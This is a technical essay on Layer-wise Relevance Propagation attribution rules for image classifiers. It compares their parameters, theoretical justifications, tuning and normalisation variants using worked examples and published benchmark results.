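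In the worked example, setting ε = 0.1 in the hidden layer changes the scores from [−3, 5] to [−2.73, 4.55], and ε = 1 changes them to [−1.5, 2.5]. Both hidden neurons have a total of 1, so all scores shrink by the same factor. In a larger network the totals differ, so ε can change the ranking of the scores. Its effect also depends on the scale of the activations, so the same ε may absorb little of the relevance in one layer and most of it in another.

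With activation functions other than ReLU, LRP-ε generally no longer matches gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues proved that the two differ only in that LRP-ε multiplies by f(z)/z where the gradient calculation multiplies by f′(z), the slope of the activation function f. For tanh, f(z)/z is still sensible because it is the average slope between 0 and z. For the sigmoid, f(z)/z becomes very large in magnitude near zero because f(0) = 0.5. It is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01, while the slope is about 0.25 at both points.

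In their experiments, LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful attributions with sigmoid and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), both of which have a positive output when the input is zero. The relevance was concentrated on a few features. GELU, an activation function common in transformers, doesn't have this problem because its output is zero when its input is zero, and the ratio of output to input, f(z)/z, always lies between 0 and 1.

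Ancona and colleagues also set random groups of pixels to zero and checked whether each group's summed attribution scores predicted the change in output. On the deep image classifier Inception V3, the gradient-based methods, including LRP-ε, predicted even the sign of the change poorly. A small ε prevents division by zero but does not remove the noise in the gradient.

### Favouring positive contributions

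LRP-γ reduces the noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (c_ij + γ c⁺_ij) / Σ_k (c_kj + γ c⁺_kj) · R_j

With γ = 0, LRP-γ is the same as LRP-0. As γ grows, negative contributions matter less, and in the limit only positive ones count.

LRP-αβ divides the relevance among positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i = Σ_j (α c⁺_ij / Σ_k c⁺_kj − β c⁻_ij / Σ_k c⁻_kj) · R_j

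In the αβ rule, α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. The positive contributions share α times the neuron's relevance and the negative ones share −β times it, so the total is unchanged if the neuron has contributions of both signs. If it has only positive ones and β is above zero, the formula passes on α times the relevance unless the software handles that case separately. The name α2β1 means α = 2 and β = 1, while α1β0 ignores negative contributions.

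The table applies these rules to the hidden layer of the worked example, where each hidden neuron has relevance 1.

| Rule | From the first hidden neuron | From the second hidden neuron | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | [2, −1] | [−5, 6] | [−3, 5] |
| γ = 0.25 | [1.67, −0.67] | [−2, 3] | [−0.33, 2.33] |
| γ = 1 | [1.33, −0.33] | [−0.71, 1.71] | [0.62, 1.38] |
| α1β0 | [1, 0] | [0, 1] | [1, 1] |
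| α2β1 | [2, −1] | [−1, 2] | [1, 1] |

Every row sums to 2, but input 1 has negative relevance in some rows and positive relevance in others. Under LRP-γ, its sign changes at about γ = 0.36, although γ does not affect the network's own computation. Anyone reporting that a feature counted against a prediction should therefore check whether its relevance stays negative at a different γ.

α1β0 and α2β1 give the same scores here because each hidden neuron has exactly one positive and one negative contribution, so each input gets α from one neuron and −β from the other. Any other α would give [1, 1] too. The αβ rule keeps the proportions within each sign and discards the balance between them: −5 against 6 counts the same as −1 against 2. If the second hidden neuron had the weights (−1, 2), as in the comparison that Vukadin and colleagues drew, the αβ scores would not change at all.

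The z+ rule divides relevance in proportion to x_i w⁺_ij, where w⁺_ij is the positive part of the weight. After a ReLU layer, all activations are zero or positive, so z+ equals α1β0. The two rules differ when an input can be negative. An input of −1 with a weight of 2 contributes −2, which z+ includes and α1β0 leaves out. Published versions of LRP-γ differ in the same way. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) applies γ to positive weights, while *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) applies it to positive contributions. On a network with negative activations, a γ that worked with one definition may not work with the other.

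#### How the parameters can go wrong

A larger γ is safe in a bias-free ReLU network, because an active neuron has a positive total and γ only increases it. This doesn't hold for GELU networks, where a neuron with a negative total can still carry relevance. If a neuron has contributions of 2 and −3, LRP-0 divides by −1. With γ = 0.5, the positive contribution grows to 3 and the denominator becomes 3 − 3 = 0, so the rule is undefined. Binder and colleagues therefore require γ to be large enough that positive contributions clearly outweigh negative ones in every neuron that has positive contributions. The minimum γ depends on the network's activations.

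For the αβ rule, the danger grows with β and with depth. If the relevance at the output is 1, Binder and colleagues prove that the positive scores t layers further back sum to at most 2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t. This limit is 524,288 for β = 1 and ten layers. With β = 0, there are no negative scores and the total stays at 1. Real networks are unlikely to approach the limit, but it fits the observation in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

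Unlike the corresponding limit for a gradient, the limit does not depend on the size of the network's weights. Binder and colleagues call this robustness and use it to explain why randomising the network's last layers changes LRP heatmaps so little. Sixt and colleagues treat the same behaviour as a defect, because it makes heatmaps independent of the class.

Much of the measured gain in stability reflects the different scales of the scores. Binder and colleagues averaged attributions over each of two sets of randomly altered copies of an image, then measured the distance between the two averages. On ResNet-50, with 25 colour-altered copies per set, the median distance for the squared gradient was 1,247 times that for β = 0. After they rescaled the averages to equal length, the ratio fell to 2.1. For β = 1 the rescaled ratio was 0.9, so the squared gradient was slightly more stable.

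### A separate rule for pixels

The first layer needs its own rule because its inputs are pixels, which can be negative after preprocessing. The value zero also has no special meaning there. It may stand for black, for grey or for the average colour, but LRP-0 always gives a pixel with the value zero a score of zero. The bounded-input rule (z^B) uses the lowest and highest values that pixel i can take, l_i ≤ 0 and h_i ≥ 0. With w⁻ for the negative part of a weight:

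R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij − l_i w⁺_ij − h_i w⁻_ij) / Σ_k (x_k w_kj − l_k w⁺_kj − h_k w⁻_kj) · R_j

The numerator is w_ij (x_i − l_i) if the weight is positive and w_ij (x_i − h_i) if the weight is negative. In both cases it is zero or positive, and it measures how much more the pixel contributes to neuron j's input than the least it could have contributed.

The bounds are also parameters, although they look like facts about the data. If the inputs of the worked example range from 0 to 1, both are already at their maximum, so negative weights contribute no relevance and the scores are [1, 1]. If they range from 0 to 2, the first hidden neuron passes back [0.67, 0.33] and the second [0.45, 0.55], so the scores become [1.12, 0.88]. Input 1 now ranks first because, although it strongly inhibits the second hidden neuron, the rule assigns it relevance for not inhibiting that neuron even more. A user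 who enters the pixel range from before preprocessing may therefore get a different ranking without any error message.

Two simpler rules ignore the input's value. The w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, which gives [1.21, 0.79] in the example. The flat rule divides it equally among all connected inputs. Both make the heatmap smoother by discarding information about individual pixels. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* tests the w² and bounded-input rules on handwritten digits. It describes the w² heatmaps as blurred and not perfectly aligned with the digits, and the bounded-input heatmaps as blurred but well aligned.

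### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Bach and colleagues proposed the first rules mainly because they conserved relevance and worked in practice. Deep Taylor Decomposition supplies a derivation. It expands each neuron's relevance around a root point, an input to the layer at which that relevance is zero. Each input then receives its weight multiplied by the distance between its actual value and its value at the root point. A neuron has many root points, and choosing one amounts to choosing a rule. To find one, start at the actual input and move in a direction v until the neuron's total reaches zero. The resulting rule is

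R_i = Σ_j w_ij v_ij / Σ_k w_kj v_kj · R_j

The first hidden neuron of the example has the weights (2, −1) and the input (1, 1), which leads to these root points:

| Rule | Direction v_i | Root point |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | x_i | (0, 0) |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 2x_i for positive weights, x_i for negative ones | (0.33, 0.67) |
| z+ | x_i for positive weights, 0 for negative ones | (0.5, 1) |
| w² | w_i | (0.6, 1.2) |
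| Bounded input, range 0 to 2 | x_i − l_i for positive weights, x_i − h_i for negative ones | (0.67, 1.33) |

The derivation also gives a reason to prefer rules whose root points are possible inputs to the layer. Inputs from a ReLU layer can't be negative, and the z+ rule always finds a non-negative root point. For pixels, the bounded-input rule finds one within the allowed range. The 2015 paper proves that z+, w² and the bounded-input rule all conserve relevance and never produce negative scores in a network with one hidden layer and no positive biases.

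The second of these properties is debatable because it assumes that no part of an input lowers the output. But Ancona and colleagues found that removing pixels with negative scores increased the output.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object to the derivation itself. A Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within the region around the input where the gradient is constant, and deep networks have a huge number of such regions, most of them tiny. Sixt and Landgraf proved that applying the expansion layer by layer doesn't enlarge the permitted region. They then examined how small changes in the input affect the root points.

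If the root points stay fixed, the decomposition reduces to the gradient times the distance between the input and its root point. That is close to gradient × input, the method whose noise the theory was supposed to avoid. If the root points move with the input, the formula for the layer below also depends on how fast they move. The theory doesn't limit that speed, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any set of scores. In practice, the software applies the finished rules without computing root points.

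Sixt and Landgraf checked the root points that the rules imply in a random three-layer network with ten inputs. For γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, where the theory requires 100%. At 13.85% of the root points, the network's output was the same as at the input, so these points can't explain where the output came from. The test shows that the rules can violate the theory's requirement, but because the network was small and untrained, it doesn't show how often this happens in networks that people use.

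The worked example has a related problem. The z+ root point (0.5, 1) is meant to show the first hidden neuron's input without the evidence that neuron detects. It sets that neuron to zero, but the second hidden neuron rises from 1 to 3.5, and so does the network's output.

The derivation is no evidence that z+ or LRP-γ gives good scores, although reviews have cited it as a reason to trust LRP. The scores may still be good. *Playing the Network Backward* offers a newer justification, which treats backward attribution as a two-player game on an extended version of the network. Gradients and the whole αβ family, including the versions with negative relevance, correspond to different equilibria of this game. α and β are weights on the moves, and the game derivation works for any permitted pair, so it shows how the rules are related but not which one to use.

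### Different rules at different depths

Since every rule has a weakness, many users combine them. A composite assigns a rule to each part of the network, usually along these lines:

| Part of an image classifier | Usual rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Final dense layers | LRP-0 or LRP-ε | Keeps negative relevance, so the result depends on the class |
| Convolutional layers | LRP-γ, z+ or αβ | Reduces noise |
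| First layer | Bounded input, w² or flat | Suits pixel values or smooths the heatmap |

*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner et al., 2020) made such a scheme popular, using LRP-0 in the dense layers and z+ or another αβ rule in the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison for geoscience, describes the same scheme and a version that adds the flat rule in the lowest layers. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) also credits Kohlbrenner et al. for its composite, LRP-CMP, but lists LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ as its ingredients. A report therefore has to list the rule and parameter for every layer, because the name of a composite is not enough to reproduce a heatmap.

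Much of the early support for composites came from looking at heatmaps. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* describes a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. Switching to a composite made the heatmaps easier to interpret, and they showed that the model used baldness as evidence both for ages 0 to 2 and for ages over 60. This finding is useful and plausible, but plausibility is weak evidence that the heatmaps are faithful.

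The composite only partly fixes the class-insensitivity of z+, because its response to the class is still coarse. In an example from Sixt and Landgraf, if the last convolutional layer has a grid of 8 × 8 positions, the dense layers can strengthen or weaken each of the 64 regions, but the pattern within a region stays nearly fixed. The scheme also relies on convolutional layers mixing little information between distant parts of an image.

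Users who don't want to choose parameters can apply α1β0 to every hidden layer, which *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes as an alternative default for images. This leaves nothing to tune, but it fully brings back the problem of attributions that depend too little on the class being explained.

### What tuning achieves

Pahde and colleagues tested how much the choice of γ matters. They divided VGG-13, an image classifier, into four groups of layers: early, middle and late convolutions, and the dense layers. For each group they tried γ values of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10, which makes 1,296 combinations. They ran every combination with and without merging BatchNorm into the neighbouring layers, and scored the 2,592 results for faithfulness, localisation, sparseness, robustness and dependence on the class.

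Each of these measures favoured a different combination. Only the early layers affected robustness, and the dense layers had the largest effect on how much the heatmap depended on the class. Only a high γ in the early layers seemed to help throughout, because it removed noise. This supports the general idea of a composite with LRP-γ near the pixels.

They also compared two ready-made composites on four classifiers. Both use LRP-ε in the dense layers. In the convolutional layers, one uses α2β1 and the other, called ε+, uses z+. Faithfulness is the AOPC with blurred patches (higher is better). Sensitivity is the average change in the scores after small changes to the image (lower is better). All values are for networks with merged BatchNorm.

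| Network | AOPC, α2β1 | AOPC, ε+ | Sensitivity, α2β1 | Sensitivity, ε+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The choice of rule hardly affected faithfulness on three of the networks, but on EfficientNet-B0, AOPC was a third lower with α2β1 than with ε+. Testing on VGG-16 alone would not have revealed this difference.

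Binder and colleagues found a similar dependence on the architecture. The CVPR 2026 version of their paper includes MoRF curves for ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and the transformer SwinV2-T, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. Faithfulness deteriorated when β was too high or γ too low. In the example heatmaps for SwinV2-T, γ = 10 is too low and γ = 1,000 is appropriate. Pahde and colleagues only searched up to γ = 10, so their best value would have been too low for this transformer. Binder and colleagues also show a variant that sets γ automatically.

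#### EVO-LRP

*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Weaver and Castillo, 2025) replaced the grid with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search. CMA-ES draws a population of candidate settings from a normal distribution, scores them, and moves and reshapes the distribution toward the best ones. This suits removal tests, whose scores have no usable gradient with respect to LRP's parameters. The paper applied one rule to all of VGG-16 but let the rule's parameter differ between layers. The search used 100 candidates per round, up to 300 rounds, and a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs.

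They ran separate searches for three objectives. Faithfulness correlation compares the summed scores of masked pixels with the output after masking, sparseness measures how concentrated the scores are, and average sensitivity is the measure described above. The results, with LRP-0 for comparison, were as follows:

| Measure | LRP-0 | Tuned LRP-ε | Tuned LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.086 | 0.058 | 1.46 |
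| Sparseness (higher is better) | 0.492 | 0.723 | 0.670 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.852 | 0.273 |

The very large improvement reported for LRP-αβ is hard to interpret. The paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but reports 1.46 for LRP-αβ and 2.24 for LIME, another explanation method. The printed formula for sparseness can't produce values below 1, and it increases as the scores become more spread out, when it should decrease for the table to make sense. The software probably computed something other than the printed formulas.

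The result for LRP-ε is odd in another way. The search allowed any ε above 0 and up to 1, and a value close to 0 would have reproduced LRP-0. Tuned for faithfulness, LRP-ε should therefore have scored at least about as well as LRP-0, but it scored a third lower. Either the search missed those small values or its gains on 64 photographs didn't carry over to others.

LRP-0 is also the only untuned version of LRP in the comparison. Without α1β0 or α2β1 as baselines, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the search and how much from using an αβ rule at all. Many people use a composite, but the search for one did not consistently beat a single rule because there were too many combinations of rules and layers to search effectively.

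### Is it circular to tune on the metric that one reports?

Zhang and colleagues tuned LRP for three measures and then reported those same measures as evidence that the explanations had improved. In the worked example, tuning γ to minimise infidelity over the two single removals, with zero as the replacement, gives a best value of about 0.13. The resulting scores are [−1, 3], and infidelity falls from 13 to 9, the lowest value possible for any two scores that sum to the output. These scores are also the Shapley values with absent inputs set to zero. Tuning selects the γ whose scores best match the effect of replacing inputs with zero, because the metric measures only that effect.

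At the nearby input (1, 0.9), the same γ gives scores of [0.03, 1.47]. The best scores there are [−0.95, 2.45], so the tuned rule gives input 1 the wrong sign. Its infidelity is 9.7, compared with 12.9 for LRP-0 and the lowest possible value of 8.7. Only part of the gain from tuning on the first input carries over.

Tuning a propagation rule's parameters on a metric is not circular if the claim is narrow. A final score on new images is fair evidence that the setting does well on that metric for images of that kind. Using the score as proof that the explanations are faithful in general is circular, because the search would have raised the score whether or not they were. New images don't solve this, because a quirk of the metric, such as the network's reaction to black squares, can raise the score on those images too. A test that replaces the removed pixels with something else, or a test for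 class sensitivity, can reveal failures that the original metric misses.

A tuned method also has an unfair advantage over untuned methods, because the best of 2,592 combinations will usually beat a single default even if all the differences are noise. A fair comparison gives every method with parameters the same search effort and includes the tuned method's usual default. Binder and colleagues show the score over a range of values for β and γ, which is more informative than reporting only the best score because readers can see how much a bad choice would lower it.

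## Whether normalisation can replace tuned parameters

Tuning requires a search for every architecture and a metric to guide it. Relevance normalisation avoids this by dividing by a quantity taken from the network, such as a neuron's output or its number of inputs, so the user has no parameter to set. LRP-0 and α1β0 also have nothing to tune, but LRP-0 is noisy in deep networks and α1β0's attributions hardly change with the class being explained, so a normalised rule has to improve on both rather than just remove the parameter.

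### Three places to divide

A method can normalise relevance within each neuron, or divide it by a single number for a whole layer or at the output. Normally, only normalisation within each neuron can change which inputs rank highest.

Most propagation rules have the form R_i = Σ_j s_ij R_j. The share s_ij depends on weights and activations but not on relevance, so each step is linear in relevance. If a method multiplies every R_j in a layer by the same positive number a, all scores in the layers below are also multiplied by a. The ranking, signs and ratios of the scores stay the same, so a removal test that uses only their order gives the same result.

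*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version. If all the neurons in a layer pass on the same multiple of the relevance they receive, dividing the final scores by their total gives the same result as normalising at every layer. LRP-ε doesn't meet this condition, because it absorbs a different share of relevance in each neuron.

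Separate factors for separate neurons can change the ranking. In the worked example, the first hidden neuron sends [2, −1] to the inputs and the second sends [−5, 6]. With factors g₁ and g₂, the scores become

[2g₁ − 5g₂, −g₁ + 6g₂]

When g₁ and g₂ are equal, they only scale the scores [−3, 5] up or down. With g₁ = 4 and g₂ = 1, the scores become [3, 2], so input 1 now ranks first and its score changes from negative to positive.

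A common factor is harmless only if it is positive and applies to every path. Raw class scores can be negative, and dividing by a negative score reverses the ranking. For example, if the class score is −2 and the relevance scores are [3, −5], dividing by the class score gives [−1.5, 2.5]. Relevance that bypasses a layer through a skip connection is also not scaled by that layer's factor, so it is no longer comparable in scale with relevance that passes through the layer.

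Dividing at the output does affect tests that use the size of the scores. Halving [−3, 5] to [−1.5, 2.5] lowers infidelity over the two single removals from 13 to 6.25, although the halved scores contain no new information about the network. Scores from all methods should therefore be on the same scale before their infidelity values are compared.

### RAP

Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP) uses the αβ idea but computes both weights separately for each neuron. Vukadin and colleagues state the rule as

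R_i = Σ_j (α_j c⁺_ij / Σ_k c⁺_kj + β_j c⁻_ij / Σ_k c⁻_kj) R_j

α_j = Σ_k c⁺_kj / Σ_k |c_kj|

β_j = Σ_k c⁻_kj / Σ_k |c_kj|

The sums over positive and negative contributions cancel, which leaves a much simpler formula:

R_i = Σ_j (c_ij / Σ_k |c_kj|) R_j

RAP thus replaces LRP-0's denominator, z_j, with the sum of the absolute contributions. That sum is zero only if every contribution is zero, so opposing contributions can't produce extreme scores. But the shares no longer add up to 1. In the worked example, the first hidden neuron passes on 1/3 of its relevance and the second passes on 1/11. The scores are [0.21, 0.21].

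RAP restores the total by shifting all neurons with non-zero relevance by the same amount, which turns these scores into [1, 1]. Vukadin and colleagues call the even split arbitrary. In a hidden layer, it also affects the layers below, because a neuron with very little relevance receives the same correction as one with a lot, which changes the ratio between them.

The tie in the example arises because the two inputs have opposing effects. Within each neuron, RAP's two scores always differ by exactly that neuron's relevance. RAP treats a conflict of 2 against 1 like a conflict of 6 against 5. In the example, input 1 scores 1 higher than input 2 in the first neuron and 1 lower in the second, so the differences cancel.

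RAP's results also depended heavily on the architecture. On ImageNet photographs, its total GAE fell from 0.097 with VGG-16 to 0.001 with ResNet-50. Its local consistency, the part of GAE that covers robustness and faithfulness, fell from 0.383 to 0.004. RAP's formula has no tunable parameters, so a poor setting could not have caused the drop, but users also had no way to adjust the formula for ResNet-50.

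### absLRP

absLRP, the rule that Vukadin and colleagues propose, keeps only the positive contributions and divides them by the neuron's absolute output:

R_i = Σ_j c⁺_ij / (|z_j| + ε) · R_j

The motivation for absLRP is the pair of networks in the worked example. α1β0 gives [1, 1] for both, although the contributions to the second hidden neuron have a combined size of 11 in one network and 3 in the other. absLRP distinguishes between them. In the network with the weights (−5, 6), the first hidden neuron passes 2/1 × 1 = 2 to input 1 and the second passes 6/1 × 1 = 6 to input 2. The scores are [2, 6], or [0.25, 0.75] after dividing by their total. If the second neuron's weights were (−17, 18), input 2 would receive nine times as much as input 1.

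Total relevance grows from 2 to 8, so absLRP doesn't conserve it. Compared with α1β0, each neuron's relevance has an extra factor, Σ_k c⁺_kj / |z_j|, which is 2 for the first hidden neuron and 6 for the second. Because these factors differ, they break the tie between the inputs, and the final rescaling can't undo them. The factor has no upper limit, since a neuron's positive contributions can be any number of times larger than its output.

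The ranking matches those from LRP-0 and the Shapley values, but input 1 gets a positive score instead of a negative one because absLRP discards the −5. When the starting relevance is positive, the rule can't produce a negative score.

The paper's pseudocode adds each contribution to its absolute value, which gives 2c⁺_ij where the formula has c⁺_ij. Rescaling removes this factor when it applies equally to all the relevance. For example, two layers of doubling turn [2, 6] into [8, 24], which still rescales to [0.25, 0.75]. In a residual network the doubling would matter, because relevance on a skip connection passes through fewer layers and is doubled less often. If the experiments used the same code, absLRP gave extra weight to the longer path through each ResNet block.

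#### Is division by a small output harmless?

If z_j is close to zero, absLRP divides by a tiny number, and an ε of 10⁻⁹ does little to prevent this. In the hidden layers of a ReLU network, however, the incoming relevance shrinks along with the output. The output cancels just as it does for LRP-0. With d_j for the relevance of neuron j divided by its activation, the rule for non-negative inputs becomes

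R_i = x_i Σ_j w⁺_ij d_j

where the sum runs over active neurons. This is the input multiplied by the gradient the network would have if its negative weights were zero and the same neurons stayed active. The per-neuron normalisation has disappeared from the calculation, so no score can explode merely because a hidden neuron's output is small.

The scores can still jump. Suppose the second hidden neuron has the weights (−5, 5 + δ), so that its output is δ and the network's output is 1 + δ:

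| δ | Relevance reaching the second neuron | absLRP passes to input 2 | α1β0 passes to input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.001 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At δ = 0.001, the neuron adds one thousandth to the output but passes back a relevance of about 5. At δ = 0, it is inactive and passes back nothing. The rescaled scores for the two inputs change from [0.29, 0.71] to [1, 0], although the output barely changes. LRP-0 has a similar jump, while α1β0 and LRP-γ approach zero smoothly.

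The stability measurements on VGG-16 fit this calculation. Vukadin and colleagues estimated how much each method's attributions changed relative to small changes in the image, so lower values mean greater stability. absLRP scored 0.23, making it less stable than α1β0 (0.126), the rule with the bounded denominator, but more stable than LRP-ε (0.341), the rule closest to the gradient.

The cancellation fails at the top of the network. For N classes, absLRP starts with a relevance of 1 for the target class and −1/N for each of the others. These values are fixed, so they don't shrink when a class score is near zero. With 1,000 classes, a target with a score of 20 and positive contributions of 30 passes back 30/20 = 1.5. An irrelevant class with a score of 0.001 and positive contributions of 10 passes back 10/0.001 × (−1/1,000) = −10. So if the rule is applied as written to raw class scores, a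 class with a score near zero can dominate the heatmap. Starting each class with a relevance proportional to its score would avoid this.

#### Results

absLRP's contrastive start, which subtracts the other classes, makes it hard to tell what the normalisation contributes. On a ReLU network, absLRP multiplies non-negative matrices, and Sixt and colleagues proved that such products converge to a single pattern regardless of the class. Much of absLRP's sensitivity to the class must therefore come from the subtraction. α1β0 doesn't have this start, so it is fairer to compare absLRP with contrastive LRP.

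On VGG-16 with ImageNet, absLRP had a GAE of 0.272 and contrastive LRP 0.120. The closest competitor was Guided Grad-CAM, which combines a coarse map of important regions with a modified gradient and scored 0.207. The order was the same on PascalVOC, a second image collection, where absLRP scored 0.238, Guided Grad-CAM 0.167 and contrastive LRP 0.112. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, absLRP lost its advantage over contrastive LRP, scoring 0.272 against 0.283. Vukadin and colleagues suspect that unequal magnitudes are less of a problem in ResNet-50, but they say its skip connections, BatchNorm or training could also be the cause.

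The removal tests give a weaker picture. These are the ROAD scores for removing the most relevant pixels first (lower is better):

| Network | absLRP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.184 | Guided Grad-CAM, 0.177 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.266 | Contrastive LRP, 0.250 |
| ViT-Base | 0.457 | Grad-CAM, 0.317 |

The first two differences were not significant. On VGG-16, the difference from α1β0 was not significant either, so changing the denominator and adding the contrastive start brought no confirmed improvement on this test. On the vision transformer, absLRP was clearly worse than Grad-CAM, which weights the features of a late layer by their gradients. Removing the least relevant pixels first gave 0.803 for absLRP and 0.833 for the best method, but this difference was not confirmed. absLRP may therefore be reasonably good at finding the background in this transformer but bad at ranking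 the important pixels.

On the transformer, absLRP still had the highest GAE score, 0.075 against 0.047 for HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM distinguished the target class better, but absLRP had much higher local consistency. This evidence gives little reason to prefer absLRP for finding the pixels the transformer's prediction depends on most.

### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, remove z_j from the denominator altogether and divide by the number of inputs. Let M_j be the number of inputs to neuron j, J_i the set of neurons that input i feeds, and N the number of neurons in their layer:

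R_i = (|J_i| / N) · Σ_{j in J_i} (c_ij / M_j) R_j

The rule is presented as having no hyperparameter and no division by small values, except at skip connections, where it needs an extra rescaling step.

In a dense layer, M_j is the same for every neuron and |J_i|/N is 1, so the only division left is by one number for the whole layer, which can't change the ranking. The important difference from LRP-0, which multiplies R_j by c_ij/z_j, is that Relative LRP doesn't divide by z_j. At each step, this gives neuron j's message an extra factor of z_j, so neurons with a large output count for more and those whose contributions almost cancel count for little.

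At the input (1, 1) of the worked example, both hidden neurons have an output of 1, so Relative LRP gives [−1.5, 2.5], which is LRP-0 divided by two. At (1, 0.9), the hidden outputs are 1.1 and 0.4. LRP-0 gives [−3, 4.5], while Relative LRP gives [0.08, 0.44]. Relative LRP's score for input 1 is now positive, although the input's Shapley value is −0.95 and removing it would raise the output from 1.5 to 5.4. The second hidden neuron, which input 1 inhibits, has lost most of its influence on the scores because its output is small.

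Nyiri and Gibaru describe conservation as holding up to a factor, but that factor depends on the input. The scores sum to half the output at (1, 1) and to about a third of it at (1, 0.9). Any scores with a non-zero sum can match the output up to some factor, so this version of conservation provides no check on the result. The varying factor also makes scores hard to compare between images. Doubling both inputs of the worked example doubles the output but multiplies the Relative LRP scores by eight, because the activations enter again at every layer.

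In convolutional layers, |J_i| differs between positions. With the padded 3 × 3 filters of VGG-16, an interior position feeds nine positions in the next layer and a corner feeds four. A corner's sum therefore has fewer terms, and the printed formula also multiplies it by a smaller |J_i|/N. This second reduction favours the middle of the image, where photographers usually place the object.

#### The test with cats and dogs

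Nyiri and Gibaru tested Relative LRP by keeping only the highest-ranked inputs and setting the rest to zero, a method they chose to avoid bias from the shape of the mask. The classifier combined the convolutional part of VGG-16 with newly trained dense layers and distinguished cats from dogs with 98% accuracy. With 15% of the inputs kept, accuracy was 81% for Relative LRP and 62% for the best competing version of LRP, a large gap given that guessing would give about 50%.

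The competitors were weak, however: LRP-0, LRP-ε with ε at 0.01 and 0.001, LRP-γ with γ at 0.25, and two αβ settings, all with fixed parameters and none in a composite. One αβ setting splits each neuron's relevance equally between the positive and negative contributions and gives both shares the same sign, a fault that Bach and colleagues warned about in 2015. Relative LRP beat several untuned rules, which is useful to someone who would otherwise pick one of them, but this doesn't show that normalisation can replace a well-chosen composite.

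On ResNet-50, LRP-ε overflowed unless ε was above 1, and LRP-γ produced very poor images, so Nyiri and Gibaru compared their method only with αβ rules on that network. Not overflowing is a practical advantage of their method, but α1β0 doesn't overflow either, and they did not include it in the comparison.

"No hyperparameter" describes the propagation formula, so the user also still has to decide how to combine and rank the scores. Nyiri and Gibaru found that inputs with negative relevance seemed to matter too, so they repeated the test using absolute values. For cats and dogs, this lowered accuracy when only a small share of the inputs remained, but the selected inputs lay closer to the animal. They then used absolute values for the ImageNet tests and summed the three colour channels of each pixel.

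### Setting γ from the activations

Instead of removing γ, a method can compute how large it has to be. For neuron j, let P_j be the sum of its positive contributions and N_j the combined size of its negative ones. The proof by Binder and colleagues that LRP-γ keeps scores within fixed limits requires, for every neuron with positive contributions,

N_j / √γ < P_j, or γ > (N_j / P_j)²

For a neuron with contributions of 2 and −3, γ must therefore exceed 2.25. If the negative contributions are 30 times as large as the positive ones, it must exceed 900. Such neurons would explain why γ = 1,000 suits the transformer SwinV2-T and γ = 10 is too low, although the example heatmaps alone can't confirm this.

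Under the condition, the upper limit on the sum of positive scores also falls as γ increases. Ten layers back from an output with relevance 1, the sum is at most about 15,000 with γ = 10 and about 700 with γ = 1,000. Even the lower limit is far above the total of 1 that α1β0 guarantees.

Using the condition directly means that one extreme neuron forces a high γ on all the others. At γ = 900, a neuron with contributions of 6 and −5 gives the negative one less than a thousandth of its relevance. The rule is then practically z+ and, like z+, would depend only weakly on the class.

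Binder and colleagues show an automatically tuned variant called lifted γ, but it still needs a number from the user. Their example for SwinV2-T uses a lifted γ of 10, the value that was too low for the ordinary rule. The automatic step seems to adapt the user's number to the network rather than replace it. If the same lifted value worked for many architectures, users could skip the search from 0.1 to 1,000. The paper's MoRF curves are for the ordinary version, so they don't show whether it does.

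### The normalised relevance measure

Xiong and colleagues normalise at every neuron and at the output. Their normalised relevance measure (NRM) assigns relevance to walks, which consist of one neuron from each layer, from input to output. A walk's relevance is the output neuron's share multiplied by the share passed back at each step, and the relevances of all walks sum to 1. A single neuron's relevance is the sum over the walks that pass through it, and the joint relevance of two neurons is the sum over the walks that pass through both.

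The shares come from an ordinary propagation rule, which the user selects. The worked example has four walks:

| Walk | LRP-0 | LRP-γ with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, first hidden neuron | 1 | 0.67 |
| Input 2, first hidden neuron | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| Input 1, second hidden neuron | −2.5 | −0.36 |
| Input 2, second hidden neuron | 3 | 0.86 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

Both columns are valid normalised measures. The first gives input 1 a relevance of −1.5 and the second gives it 0.31, so normalisation doesn't determine even the sign of a relevance. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the propagation matrices depend on the choice of rule. They used LRP-0 for a small digit classifier and a composite of the flat rule, z+ and LRP-ε for VGG-16.

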